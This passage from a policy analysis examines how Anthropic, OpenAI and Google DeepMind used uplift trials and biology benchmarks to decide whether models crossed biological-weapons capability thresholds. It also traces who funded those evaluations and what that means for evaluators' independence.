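| Expectations | People may try harder or give up because of their group | Participants knew their group, but the people testing samples did not |

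Paskov and colleagues regard changing models as the problem in this table most specific to AI. A drug stays the same during a trial, but a company can alter a chatbot without telling the researchers. One interviewee noticed the same model refusing more requests after an update. If everyone in the model group gets a change at the same time, as with the new releases in the Active Site trial, the comparison between groups remains fair. But it measures the effect of access to a changing set of models over eight weeks, not the effect of any one model.

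Contamination is also harder to prevent than in a drug trial, because participants can usually get the treatment at home. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting these evaluations, adds that search engines now include AI and return some pages written by it. Active Site could block chatbots and search summaries, but it could not remove all AI-written text from the web. As that text becomes more useful, the measured advantage of having a model shrinks, even if the total help available from AI is growing.

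These problems could bias the result in opposite directions. AI use in the control group and poor prompting would make models look less helpful than they could be, but Ho and Berg point out that a ready-made laboratory could make them look more helpful than they would be to an attacker starting from scratch. According to METR's account, nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate real effects.

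One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees complained that people confuse users' current skill with AI with the skill they would have a few years after a model's release, once they had more practice. Active Site measured current skill, but a developer deciding whether to release a model also needs to know how skilled users would become.

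## How developers used the results to decide whether a threshold was crossed

In the system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic divided its tests into two kinds. Most were rule-out evaluations, which are meant to show that a model is below a capability threshold. Rule-in evaluations are meant to show that a model has crossed one. They are much harder to run because they require the model to succeed reliably on harder tasks and usually involve a human uplift trial. A developer can therefore lose its evidence that a model is safe well before it has good evidence that the model is dangerous. Anthropic was in this position by May 2025 and OpenAI by July.

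### Claude Opus 4 and the first stronger safeguards

According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company decided after releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet that it would apply its level 3 safeguards (ASL-3) to its next most advanced model, Opus 4, even if it had not yet established that the model needed them. It wanted the protections to be ready in time and expected to need practice in running them. They included classifiers that block a narrow range of harmful answers (at first only about biological weapons), rewards for people who report universal jailbreaks, and more than 100 security controls.

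When Anthropic released Opus 4, it said it had not determined whether the model needed these safeguards. It called applying them a precaution that its policy allowed, and said it might return to the lower level of protection if further testing put the model below the threshold. But in the same announcement, it explained that the policy requires the stronger safeguards unless the company has determined that a model is sufficiently far below the threshold. Anthropic had not determined that for Opus 4, so it had little choice under its own policy.

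The next table compares the main published results for both models with the cut-offs Anthropic had set.

| Test | Cut-off | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written uplift trial | Up to 2.8 times is acceptable; 5 times or more is a significant added risk | 2.53 times | 1.70 times |
| Long virology task 1, done by the model alone | Below 50% rules the model out; above 80% rules it in | 83% | 55% |
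| Long virology task 2, done by the model alone | Same | 72% | 63.5% |
| Questions about biological weapons | Equal to or better than experts on 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Expert average of 22.1% | Above | Above |
| Four parts of LAB-Bench | Human level on all four | Reached on three | Near it on three |

The results for Opus 4 were mixed. It beat the experts on the Virology Capabilities Test, but so had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic considered the test saturated. Opus 4 did slightly worse than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the 33 questions closest to the hazard. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had beaten the experts on 18 of them, although Anthropic thought the human grading of these questions was unreliable. Specialists from Deloitte questioned the models for three days and found that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in some parts of the path to a weapon but still made errors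 that would have stopped many attackers.

The score of 83% on the first virology task was above the line Anthropic had set for ruling a model in, but Anthropic said only that the results on the two tasks had increased its concern. It had good reason not to treat the score as proof, because that was the best of five attempts. The 72% on the second task also allowed five attempts. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, *p*, then 1 − (1 − *p*)⁵ = 0.72, so *p* is about 22%. Counting the best attempt is sensible in a rule-out test, where the danger is underestimating the model, but it makes a high score much weaker evidence that the model can help a novice, who may not know which of five answers to trust.

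Anthropic itself made this argument about another test in the same document, a set of questions on the creative engineering of harmless organisms. Opus 4 averaged 0.45 on those questions, but scored 0.81 if graders counted only the best of 30 answers to each. Anthropic preferred the average because an attacker could not check which answers were right.

Sonnet 4 scored in the middle range on both virology tasks, which under Anthropic's scale meant that more evaluation was needed. Its result in the uplift trial also came from an earlier version that was probably less capable. Anthropic still concluded that Sonnet 4 was below the threshold and released it with the older safeguards. That conclusion is defensible, since Sonnet 4 scored below Opus 4 on most of the tests, but it rested on an overall judgement because the cut-offs alone would not have settled the question for either model.

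Anthropic was much more confident that Opus 4 was below CBRN-4, the threshold concerning state weapons programmes, though the published evidence was thinner. One expert spent two days looking for signs that the model could help specialists develop new threats, and found it about as capable as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On four of six computational biology tasks, every model tested scored clearly below the cutoff for ruling out CBRN-4 capability, but on one of the other two, half of the new models' answers were above that cutoff.

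The creative biology questions had no passing score. The SecureBio researchers who wrote them expected human experts to score about 10%, far below what either Claude 4 model scored. Anthropic treated a score similar to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's as weak evidence of safety. It also acknowledged that this reasoning is flawed, because if each model only has to resemble the one before it, a series of small gains can cross a threshold unnoticed. The company withheld some results as too sensitive, so its full case may have been stronger.

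Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said that Opus 4 had advised novices on producing biological weapons more effectively than earlier models, according to Perrigo in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*. The uplift trial supports this only weakly because its groups were so small. An improvement over the last model also does not show that a novice could now produce such a weapon.

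### ChatGPT agent and Google DeepMind's early warning

In April 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outscored nearly all of SecureBio's virologists. In June, according to BGR, OpenAI still placed o3 below the High threshold, so it evidently did not consider that result enough to cross it. In July, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could carry out tasks on a computer and draw on a user's other applications, and announced that it would treat the product as High in biology and chemistry.

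OpenAI gave a reason close to Anthropic's in its *ChatGPT agent* system card. The company did not have "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, its definition of High, but chose to be cautious. Boaz Barak of OpenAI defended the decision in a Fortune article (2025), saying that although OpenAI could not be sure of the danger, it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without such protections. These included refusing suspicious requests and flagging some of them for expert review.

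OpenAI's phrase "treat as High" describes a decision about safeguards and leaves open whether the model had the ability that defines the threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-5* repeated the same reasoning almost word for word for the company's next flagship, released weeks later, so OpenAI still had no clearer answer. By 2026, OpenAI had extended this treatment to its faster everyday models, beginning with GPT-5.5 Instant, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant*. Once a developer has the safeguards, it is easier to extend them to another model than to prove that the model does not need them.

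In its framework, Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold for its tests below each Critical Capability Level, so that a warning should come before a model reaches that level. In August 2025, the company reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the alert threshold for CBRN on its early-warning tests, but it did not announce that the model had reached the Critical Capability Level.

An alert is easier to justify than a finding that a model is dangerous, because the developer is only claiming that the model is getting close. But someone still has to choose the score that triggers the alert and decide what further evidence would justify a finding of danger. Google DeepMind had published little evidence that could support such a finding. The Future of Life Institute listed no human uplift trial for the company in July 2025, and Ho and Berg counted about four-fifths of the company's published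 biological evaluations as benchmarks. Benchmarks can support a warning, but they cannot show how much better a novice does with the model.

### Why Anthropic rewrote its policy

Anthropic intended its decision on Opus 4 to be provisional, but further testing did not resolve it. When it replaced its policy with version 3.0 on 24 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that its capability levels had turned out to be "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Models had clearly come close to some thresholds, but evaluation science was not advanced enough to establish whether they had crossed them.

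Anthropic's main example was biology. Its models now passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests were not enough to argue strongly that the risk was high either. The company had supported a large wet-lab trial to get better evidence, but it described the results as ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had appeared by the time the study was finished. That description fits the Active Site trial, whose results made a very large benefit to novices unlikely but could not distinguish between no benefit and a doubling of a small success rate.

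Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, recalled in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic had activated ASL-3 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. He concluded that it had been wrong to imagine a single "risk line" that a company would cross early enough to prevent harm but late enough for the evidence to persuade governments to act.

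Karnofsky also criticized the incentives under the old policy. If Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed CBRN-4, it would have had to meet a level of protection that Karnofsky thought it could reach only by pausing development, possibly for years. He said this created "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models fell short of the threshold. He did not think the company had made any unreasonable calls, but outsiders cannot check that. His admission of pressure matters more because the public evidence for ruling out CBRN-4 in 2025 was thin.

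Version 3.0 removed much of that pressure by making the consequences of declaring a threshold crossed less serious for the company. Anthropic no longer promises to pause if it cannot bring risk down to an acceptable level. It separates the protections it will maintain on its own from the stronger ones it recommends to the whole industry. It also publishes a risk report every three to six months. Williams and Freund at first disliked the change, mainly because dropping the promise to pause makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They came to think it better for the company to be honest about its constraints than to leave in place a promise it would not carry out. They also point out that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of its public reports.

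Anthropic had been moving away from tests fixed in advance. In its 2024 policy revision, it replaced them with a requirement to argue that a model was sufficiently far from a threshold, because its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. It also dropped a numerical safety margin because it could not confidently predict how abilities would grow. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), it wrote that it could not specify in detail beforehand which evaluations would establish that a model had passed a threshold. Evaluators can therefore use better tests as they appear, but outsiders have no predefined result that would oblige the company to say a model had crossed a threshold.

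### The biological thresholds after February 2026

Version 3.0 separated known chemical and biological weapons from novel ones, and dropped radiological and nuclear weapons. The lower threshold covers known weapons and is close to the old CBRN-3. It still concerns significant help to people with a basic technical background, but now specifies weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages". Anthropic has kept this wording through *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July. It has also promised to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, so another test of how much its leading models help novices would change little about what the company does.

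The upper threshold, for novel weapons, changed in version 3.3 on 26 May. Versions 3.1 and 3.2 had not changed it, and version 3.4 kept the new wording.

| | Version 3.0, February 2026 | Version 3.4, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets help | Threat actors such as "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" | A "well-resourced team", for example with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes |
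| What the model can do | "Significantly help" them make or obtain a weapon and deploy it | "Functionally substitute" for one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists |
| Compared with | No baseline named | For example, a world with only the best AI models of 2023 |
| Possible harm | Far beyond that of COVID-19 | Comparable to or worse than that of COVID-19 |

Anthropic has described this change in two ways. In its update log, Anthropic (2026) wrote that version 3.3 "revises" the threshold to follow the danger it has in mind more closely. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, it called the change a clarification of what it had always intended, and said that its earlier arguments for why models were below the threshold would still hold. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record kept by a service that tracks changes in company documents, reproduces the passage.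 (CB-2 is Anthropic's label for the upper threshold and CB-1 its label for the lower one.)

"Revises" is more accurate because the new wording changes the result in some cases. Suppose a model saves a team of experts months of work at many stages but cannot do what a world-leading specialist does. It could meet the February threshold, since it significantly helps the team, but not the current one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects to this narrowing because a model might make a novel weapon easier to develop without replacing scarce expertise.

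The revision also lowers the amount of harm required to cross the threshold. A model that could stand in for a specialist in developing a weapon about as damaging as COVID-19 would now qualify, whereas the February wording required far greater harm. Because the revision is stricter about the kind of help a model must provide, nobody can say in general whether it makes the threshold easier or harder to reach.

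This also limits the claim that the old arguments still hold. If Anthropic had shown that a model gave expert teams no significant help, that would also show the model could not replace a leading specialist. But if Anthropic had argued only that a model could not help cause anything far worse than COVID-19, the model might still be able to help cause something as bad. Anthropic would have to check each past argument to see which kind it was.

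The news site gentic.news reports that in the system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 met the lower threshold, for known weapons, but not the one for novel weapons, and that it applied protections for both. The finding on known weapons goes further than the company's statement about Opus 4 a year earlier. Anthropic reached it without a decisive laboratory result, since no randomized wet-lab trial of 2026 models appears to have been published.

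Anthropic's risk report of 14 August covers the period up to 15 July. The company rated the risk from both known and novel weapons as low, with substantial uncertainty about the novel ones, according to a summary on the investment platform Webull. As before, it did not say that its models could replace the scarce experts. The risk from known weapons can be rated low even if a model has crossed the lower threshold, because the rating takes safeguards into account, while the threshold concerns only what the model can do.

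That makes the rating depend on whether the safeguards are running. In the same report, Anthropic disclosed that for eleven months it had handled contractors' conversations without the biology classifiers, a failure that a correct threshold decision would not have prevented. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* described this as the most serious disclosure in the report. Anthropic said it had fixed the problem and found no evidence of misuse, but acknowledged that similar gaps might exist elsewhere.

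### Evidence that arrives after the release

The Active Site trial began about a month after Anthropic released Opus 4 and ended in August 2025. On 24 February 2026, after Anthropic had released Opus 4.6, Karnofsky still described the trial's results as forthcoming. The trial therefore could not have informed the May 2025 decision, though it could help explain it in retrospect.

One of the trial's leaders wrote in the personal account that METR published that month that a trial like this one cannot fit into the days or weeks before a release. Four newer models came out before its laboratory work ended. Preparation took even longer, because the organisers had to design and pilot the tasks, get ethical approval and recruit participants. It occupied a team of four for more than a year. The trial leader considers a shortage of people able to run such studies a bigger obstacle than money, and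 expects later trials to be quicker now that the methods exist.

For years this mismatch mattered less because models did worse than experts on biology benchmarks, and developers could use those scores to help rule out risk within their release schedules. Models now beat experts on most of these benchmarks, so METR's account proposes adding large trials about twice a year, each covering several models. Developers would still run benchmarks before every release and would use the trials to check what the scores mean in practice. Adding another model to a trial is fairly easy once the participants are in place. If decisions ever needed constant evidence, organisers could keep recruiting participants as new models appeared.

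Even on that schedule, if later trials took six months to report, as this one did, each result would describe models at least six months old when published and at least a year old when the next result replaced it. Faster analysis would shorten this delay, since the laboratory work lasted only eight weeks.

The account lists several limits. The proposal works only if a company can partly undo a release, for example by tightening the safeguards on a model it runs on its own computers. Nobody can recall a model whose weights are already public. The proposal also assumes that a few months of higher risk between trials would be tolerable, which depends on misuse being unlikely and the possible damage not being too great. The Active Site trial directly tested only one danger, a novice using AI for laboratory work. The novel-weapons threshold depends on whether AI helps expert teams design new weapons,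 and trials of that would be much harder to run.

The account also advises developers to build and test safeguards before trial results arrive, and to decide in advance which results would require them. Classifiers probably took teams of engineers months to build, so a company that waited for a trial to show danger would have no tested safeguards ready. Anthropic did build and test safeguards beforehand with Opus 4. The advice to decide in advance which results matter is harder to reconcile with version 3.0, in which the company declined to specify which evaluations would be decisive.

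### Workable rules or unmeasurable ones

There is a good case that the tests made the thresholds workable. Two companies learned from them that they could no longer show their models were safe, and both strengthened their protections before anyone had demonstrated a danger. Karnofsky writes that researchers at Anthropic prioritized the new classifiers largely because the policy required resistance to jailbreaks, and that this goal led departments with other priorities to work together. The companies could act without a precise measurement because they had a rule for what to do when measurement failed.

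But the thresholds are more specific. They describe whether a model significantly or meaningfully helps a person with basic training make a weapon. The evidence available in 2025 settled very little about this. Anthropic and OpenAI both said they did not know the answer, and better evidence over the following months did not resolve the question. Anthropic's later finding on Mythos 5 came after models had improved for another year, and it still depended on a judgement about what "significantly" means. The thresholds, as the companies had written them, failed as measurements of the ability they describe.

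The two readings fit together once the cost of acting is taken into account. Suppose *q* is the chance that a model has crossed a threshold, *L* is the expected loss from releasing such a model without extra safeguards, and *C* is the cost of the safeguards. If the safeguards work, a company should use them whenever

*q* × *L* > *C*, or *q* > *C* / *L*.

If the loss would be 50 times the cost, a 2% chance is enough. A test that cannot show whether *q* is 10% or 60% is therefore adequate for this decision, since both values are above 2%, even though it cannot establish that a model is dangerous.

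ASL-3 fits that description, since Anthropic reports that it could introduce those safeguards alone and at a reasonable cost. CBRN-4 does not, because the required response might be a pause of years. That makes *C* very large, and the same vague evidence is no longer enough to decide what to do. Uncertainty led Anthropic to act as if Opus 4 might have crossed the lower threshold. The evidence about the upper threshold was also weak, but Anthropic concluded that the model was far below it, and later rewrote the policy before it had to test that conclusion against a more capable model. The report by gentic.news calls this kind of gap a structural bias towards "not crossed" and suggests intermediate warning levels as a remedy. Google DeepMind's alert is one such level. It can prompt a company to prepare earlier, but it does not reduce *C* when the required response is a pause.

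Anthropic had also hoped that when a model reached a dangerous level, the evidence would help persuade other developers and governments to act. Precautionary decisions did not supply that evidence. A company can strengthen its own safeguards because it is unsure whether a model is dangerous, but it has a much harder time persuading a competitor or a legislature to accept large burdens for the same reason. Anthropic acknowledged that its uncertainty had left it with a weak case for others to act.

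## Who commissioned and paid for the studies

Developers used both their own tests and tests from outside groups to judge whether models had reached their capability thresholds. For example, Anthropic relied partly on a virology test from SecureBio and biology tasks from FutureHouse when it decided how to release Claude Opus 4. Funding records give some idea of whether outside groups did such work because of the thresholds or would have done it anyway.

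The next table covers sixteen of the main published studies. It leaves out the laboratory pilots that Anthropic and AISI have described in only a few sentences, and assessments of single models before release. The last column sorts the studies into four groups:

- Own threshold: a developer ran or contracted the study to test its own threshold.
- Joint: developers paid for it together, usually alongside foundations.
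- Adopted: philanthropy or government paid, and developers later used the test in system cards or safety frameworks.
- No known link: nothing public connects the study's origin to a threshold.

| Study | Published | Who paid | Who began it | Stated link to a threshold | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 red-teaming | March 2023 | OpenAI | OpenAI | None; no threshold existed | No known link |
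| MIT classroom exercise | June 2023 | Not established | MIT researchers | None; no threshold existed | No known link |
| Anthropic red-teaming | July 2023 | Anthropic | Anthropic | None; no threshold existed | No known link |
| RAND planning trial | January 2024 | Gifts to RAND and its operating income | RAND | None | No known link |
| OpenAI written trial | January 2024 | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI's framework sketched the design | Own threshold |
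| WMDP | March 2024 | Main funder not stated | Center for AI Safety and Scale AI | Cites developers' frameworks in general | Adopted |
| LAB-Bench | July 2024 | Open Philanthropy | FutureHouse | None known | Adopted |
| AISI long-form tasks | December 2024 | UK government | AISI | None known | No known link |
| Virology Capabilities Test | April 2025 | AI Safety Fund | SecureBio | None in the funder's account | Joint |
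| Anthropic written trial, Opus 4 | May 2025 | Anthropic | Anthropic | Yes, with cut-offs | Own threshold |
| Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark | 2025 | AI Safety Fund | Nemesys Insights | None in the funder's account | Joint |
| Anthropic virology trials | 2025–2026 | Anthropic | Anthropic | Yes, with cut-offs | Own threshold |
| Los Alamos pilot | December 2025 | Los Alamos; OpenAI supplied models | Los Alamos and OpenAI | Yes, OpenAI's framework | Own threshold |
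| Active Site trial | February 2026 | Frontier Model Forum, Sentinel Bio, Packard Foundation | Active Site | None named | Joint |
| Novice trial by Zhang and colleagues | 2026 | Not established | Researchers at Scale AI, SecureBio and elsewhere | None known | No known link |
| TroubleshootingBench | In use by July 2026 | OpenAI | OpenAI | Yes, OpenAI's High threshold | Own threshold |

On this list, developers ran or contracted five studies to test their own thresholds and jointly funded three. They adopted two that others had paid for, and six have no known link to a developer. These counts cover only this list, not the whole field. Private contracts become public only if someone discloses them, and the people Paskov and colleagues interviewed expected that three of their sixteen uplift studies would never be made public. Developers therefore probably commissioned a larger share of all studies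 than of those listed here, but nobody outside the companies can say how much larger.

Some of the placements are debatable. Public money paid for the Los Alamos pilot, but it is grouped with the developers' own tests because OpenAI helped start the pilot and tied it to OpenAI's framework. WMDP fits its group loosely, since its main funder is unclear and the clearest example of its use is in G42's safety framework rather than in a system card.

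### The AI Safety Fund and the Active Site trial

Developers and philanthropic donors set up the AI Safety Fund in late 2023, with more than $10 million for safety research. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, the money came from the Forum's four founding members (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) and from donors including the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and Jaan Tallinn. The Forum does not give the split, so outsiders cannot tell how much of any grant came from the developers.

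The Frontier Model Forum reports that the fund supported the Virology Capabilities Test and the bacterial benchmark. A later round gave more than $5 million to 11 groups, chosen from over 100 proposals. SecureBio received a grant to test whether AI agents can carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm. That description fits ABC-Bench, although the Forum does not name the benchmark.

The AI Safety Fund's *RFP* (2024), a call for biosecurity proposals, offered $350,000 to $600,000 per project for work including benchmarks, red-teaming and uplift studies. It listed the RAND and OpenAI trials and WMDP as relevant reading, but did not mention any developer's threshold. Proposals were due in January 2025, three months before SecureBio released the Virology Capabilities Test, so the call almost certainly came too late to have prompted that test.

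The Active Site trial had separate funding. Hong and colleagues list grants from the Frontier Model Forum, the Packard Foundation and Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works on pandemic prevention. They write that the funders were consulted on parts of the design but had no authority over the design or how Active Site carried it out. Staff at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon also helped with design and operations.

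The funders had a more formal role in publication. A ten-member advisory board advised on the design, considered the ethical risks of publishing and authorised publication. The Forum and Sentinel Bio each had one representative on it. When the Forum announced the study, it said that an "independent advisory board" would review the results and determine whether and when to release them. The other eight members did not represent these two funders, so neither funder could have blocked publication by a majority vote without support from others. But the assurance that funders had no authority over design and implementation does not cover the decision to publish.

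### Philanthropic and government money

Open Philanthropy, a large American funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, recommended a grant of $2,946,250 to FutureHouse for benchmarks of how well language models do biology research. The grant came from an open call for tests of AI agents on consequential real-world tasks, and Open Philanthropy classed it as work on the risks of advanced AI. FutureHouse aims to build AI systems that can do scientific research semi-autonomously, so it had its own reason to want a benchmark that can measure progress towards that goal as well as towards a dangerous capability.

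The funding for WMDP is harder to trace. When Li and colleagues announced the benchmark, they said the Center for AI Safety had convened the consortium with Scale AI. They put the cost of developing the questions at more than $200,000. In their paper, they acknowledge a doctoral fellowship for one author and a training programme's support for two others, but no grant for the benchmark itself. The two organisations that led the work may have paid for most of it from their own budgets.

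RAND (2024) attributes the funding for its planning trial to "gifts from RAND supporters and income from operations", without naming the donors. Open Philanthropy was an important donor to RAND around that time. Its *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* records a gift of $10.5 million in October 2023, part of it for a research fund on emerging technology and security that Open Philanthropy had launched with an earlier gift of $5.5 million. Open Philanthropy also recommended $14 million that RAND's president, Jason Matheny, assigned to biosecurity. Open Philanthropy is therefore a plausible source of the trial's funding, but none of these records mentions the trial. AI companies gave RAND secure access to the models, but there is no sign that any of them commissioned the study.

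Los Alamos National Laboratory paid for its pilot from its own research and development programme, and OpenAI provided the models. *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (Los Alamos, 2025) says that OpenAI also contributed insights into how the models work, while the laboratory supplied the technical expertise and experimental design. Romero-Severson and colleagues thank two OpenAI employees for technical assistance and discussions. One of them, Tejal Patwardhan, was the first author of OpenAI's written trial.

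SecureBio gets money from almost every kind of funder in the field. In their review of 2025, Mueller and Donoughe report a multi-year grant from Coefficient Giving, several grants from the Frontier Model Forum, licences sold to multiple developers, a contract with CAISI, and a share of a contract with the EU's AI Office. Open Philanthropy had earlier recommended $4 million over three years for SecureBio's general costs.

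For three years under the European contract, SecureBio will supply biological evaluations, including the Virology Capabilities Test, for the European Commission's assessments of models. Nemesys Insights, which built the bacterial benchmark, is in the same consortium, so the makers of both benchmarks that the AI Safety Fund supported now also work for a regulator.

### What the work cost

The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, according to the personal account that METR published. The same account estimates that the Virology Capabilities Test cost $0.4 million and LAB-Bench cost $2.9 million. It concludes that large trials are comparable in cost to leading benchmarks.

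The LAB-Bench figure weakens that comparison because it equals Open Philanthropy's entire $2.9 million grant for two years of work on benchmarks. Good Ventures' *FutureHouse — Benchmarks for Biology Research and Development* dates the award to March 2024, four months before LAB-Bench came out, so much of the money may have paid for later work. In that case, LAB-Bench itself cost less than $2.9 million. The virology test is probably a fairer comparison, and the trial cost nearly five times as much as that test.

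The trial cost about $12,400 per participant. The virology test cost about $1,240 for each of its 322 questions, roughly 25 times as much as WMDP, which cost about $50 for each of the 4,157 questions in its original version. But the virology questions measured practical problem-solving that WMDP's simpler format could not.

Benchmarks are cheap to rerun, but METR points out that models now beat most of them within months, which gives a developer less time to spread the cost of building one. This argument is good if a benchmark is meant to show that models are still worse than experts. It is weaker for tests such as the Virology Capabilities Test, where the share of correct answers remains informative after models have passed the experts.

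A trial large enough to settle the question would also cost more than $1.9 million. With 153 participants, Active Site's trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. If the control group's success rate were equally low, an 80% chance would require about 640 people, by a standard approximation. At $12,400 each, that would cost about $8 million, or most of the AI Safety Fund's original budget. The actual cost would probably be lower, because the costs of setting up a laboratory and designing the tasks do not rise in proportion to the number of participants.

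Funders' grant terms also affect which studies get done. The AI Safety Fund's 2024 call limited projects to one year and $600,000. A test like SecureBio's would fit within those limits, but the Active Site trial cost more than three times the maximum and took over a year to prepare and run. Calls with such limits will therefore tend to produce benchmarks and small studies, even if everyone agrees that large trials would be more informative.

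### Whether the thresholds caused the work

Four of the sixteen studies began before Anthropic announced the first developer threshold in September 2023, so a threshold could not have prompted them. OpenAI, the MIT researchers and Anthropic had published their exercises by July 2023. RAND published its results in January 2024, but its report reproduces a conversation with a model held on 16 August 2023.

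OpenAI's written trial is a less clear case than its place in the table suggests. The company published its framework in December 2023 and the trial's results at the end of January 2024. It could hardly have recruited a hundred people, run the sessions and graded five tasks from each of them in that time, so it had almost certainly started the trial before it published the framework. The mock scorecard probably described work already under way, and the threshold and the test seem to have developed together.

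Developers faced several other pressures at about the same time as the thresholds appeared. In the White House pledges of July 2023, they promised to test models before release, partly through independent experts, and named biosecurity as one of the risks to test for. These pledges would have created demand for red-teaming even without the thresholds. They explain the later studies less well, because developers did not promise trials comparing novices with and without a model.

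In October 2023, a US executive order gave the Department of Energy's national laboratories a role in evaluating advanced models, including their biological capabilities. OpenAI (2024) and Los Alamos National Laboratory both linked their joint study to this order. OpenAI also said that the study would follow its Preparedness Framework and was consistent with the Seoul commitments. The laboratory decided to pay for the pilot itself, which fits a government priority, but the interest in how much a model helps novices fits OpenAI's threshold. Either the government's priority or OpenAI's threshold could have been enough to start the study.

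Stated motives are also unreliable evidence of why a study was done. When Li and colleagues announced WMDP in March 2024, they began with the executive order. A later version of their paper begins instead with the White House's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, more than a year after the benchmark. President Trump had revoked the order in January 2025, so the researchers had an obvious reason to cite a newer policy. But a reader who saw only the later version could easily think the plan had prompted the benchmark.

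The new government institutes had their own reasons to create tests. AISI has evaluated models since November 2023 and needed methods that worked for companies with different thresholds. It would probably have developed something like its long-form tasks even if no developer had published a framework.

Public concern about AI and biological weapons came before both the thresholds and the government measures, and probably contributed to all of them. The MIT exercise was an early example of that concern. RAND thanks Matheny for stressing the importance of its research on AI and biological risk, which suggests that its leadership's priorities were enough to start the trial. If the same concern led to both the thresholds and the studies, the studies would have come after the thresholds even where the thresholds had no effect on them.

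A study's design is better evidence than its date of whether a capability threshold prompted it. Testing a threshold about novices requires a study that recruits people with little training, compares them with a group without the model, and sets a result that would count as crossing the threshold. Anthropic's written trial of Opus 4 had all three features. A comparison group alone is weak evidence, because RAND had already used one before the first threshold and Anthropic had recommended an experiment of that kind in July 2023.

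By this standard, the evidence linking the Active Site trial to the companies' thresholds is strong but circumstantial. The trial's participants closely matched the people that Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds describe. In May 2025, a month before the trial began, the Frontier Model Forum said that its members' thresholds shared a main focus on help for non-experts. It also described the study as essential for building appropriate safeguards. Anthropic discussed the results when explaining why it had rewritten its policy. But the trial did not define how much uplift would count as dangerous, and Sentinel Bio had a reason to fund it whether or not any company had a threshold.

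The link to thresholds is weaker for the Virology Capabilities Test. The Forum said the test was meant to answer a question facing both developers and regulators. On its page *AI and Biotechnology Risks*, SecureBio presents its measurement work as a way to assess catastrophic biological risk, and mentions thresholds only when it discusses how to reduce that risk. People from SecureBio had also worked on the MIT exercise before any threshold existed.

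Only three of the sixteen studies can be attributed to a threshold with much confidence: Anthropic's two sets of written trials and OpenAI's TroubleshootingBench. The thresholds could have prompted at most twelve, since the other four began too early. The range is wide because the records usually show who paid for a study but seldom why, and because any one of several causes could have been enough to prompt it.

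### Commissioned for a threshold or used for one

There is much better evidence that developers used outside work to judge their thresholds. Anthropic used the Virology Capabilities Test and parts of LAB-Bench in its decision on Opus 4. OpenAI rewrote LAB-Bench's troubleshooting questions for its own tests of the High threshold, and G42 listed WMDP's biology questions in its safety framework. Mueller and Donoughe write that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI have all cited SecureBio's tests in model cards or risk frameworks.

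OpenAI's use of FutureHouse's questions to assess its own threshold does not show that anyone commissioned them for that purpose. The original purpose matters because a benchmark designed to measure progress in research may have no score that corresponds to "significant" help for a novice, so the developer has to choose one afterwards. OpenAI did this for ProtocolQA by recruiting 19 scientists and using their scores as the comparison.

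Developers' use of a test can still lead to new work. Once they need the test for every release, its makers can sell licences, write harder versions and hire staff to run assessments. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on reporting biological evaluations calls these evaluations a critical tool and notes that many developers have committed to them in their safety frameworks. The thresholds may therefore better explain why this work continued and grew than how it began.

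### Independence when the tested companies pay

An evaluator that depends on a developer for income has a reason to avoid upsetting it. Even if the developer never asks for a favourable result, an evaluator that hopes for another contract could choose milder wording, give the company the benefit of the doubt on an unclear result, or leave a difficult question for the next assessment. Outsiders would find this bias very hard to detect.

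SecureBio asks developers to cover the cost of some assessments, accepts no funding for others, and states in each public report which arrangement applied. It never accepts payment that depends on the results, and it does not let developers control its research through money or organisational power. *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* sets out similar rules for Apollo Research, another evaluator. Apollo argues that a healthy evaluation industry should pay its testers fairly, as older industries do, and it generally asks the companies it works for to pay market rates. It does not accept payment that depends on the outcome, or other grants or investments from those companies.

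These rules prevent the crudest abuses, such as a bonus for a good result. They do less about an evaluator's incentive to please a company in the hope of future work, because the company can pay in full for a critical report and hire someone else next time. Disclosure helps readers judge this risk but does not remove the incentive. Mueller and Donoughe report that SecureBio also supplied training data and lists of dangerous topics that developers used in designing several frontier models. If SecureBio later tests one of those models, it is partly assessing its own work.

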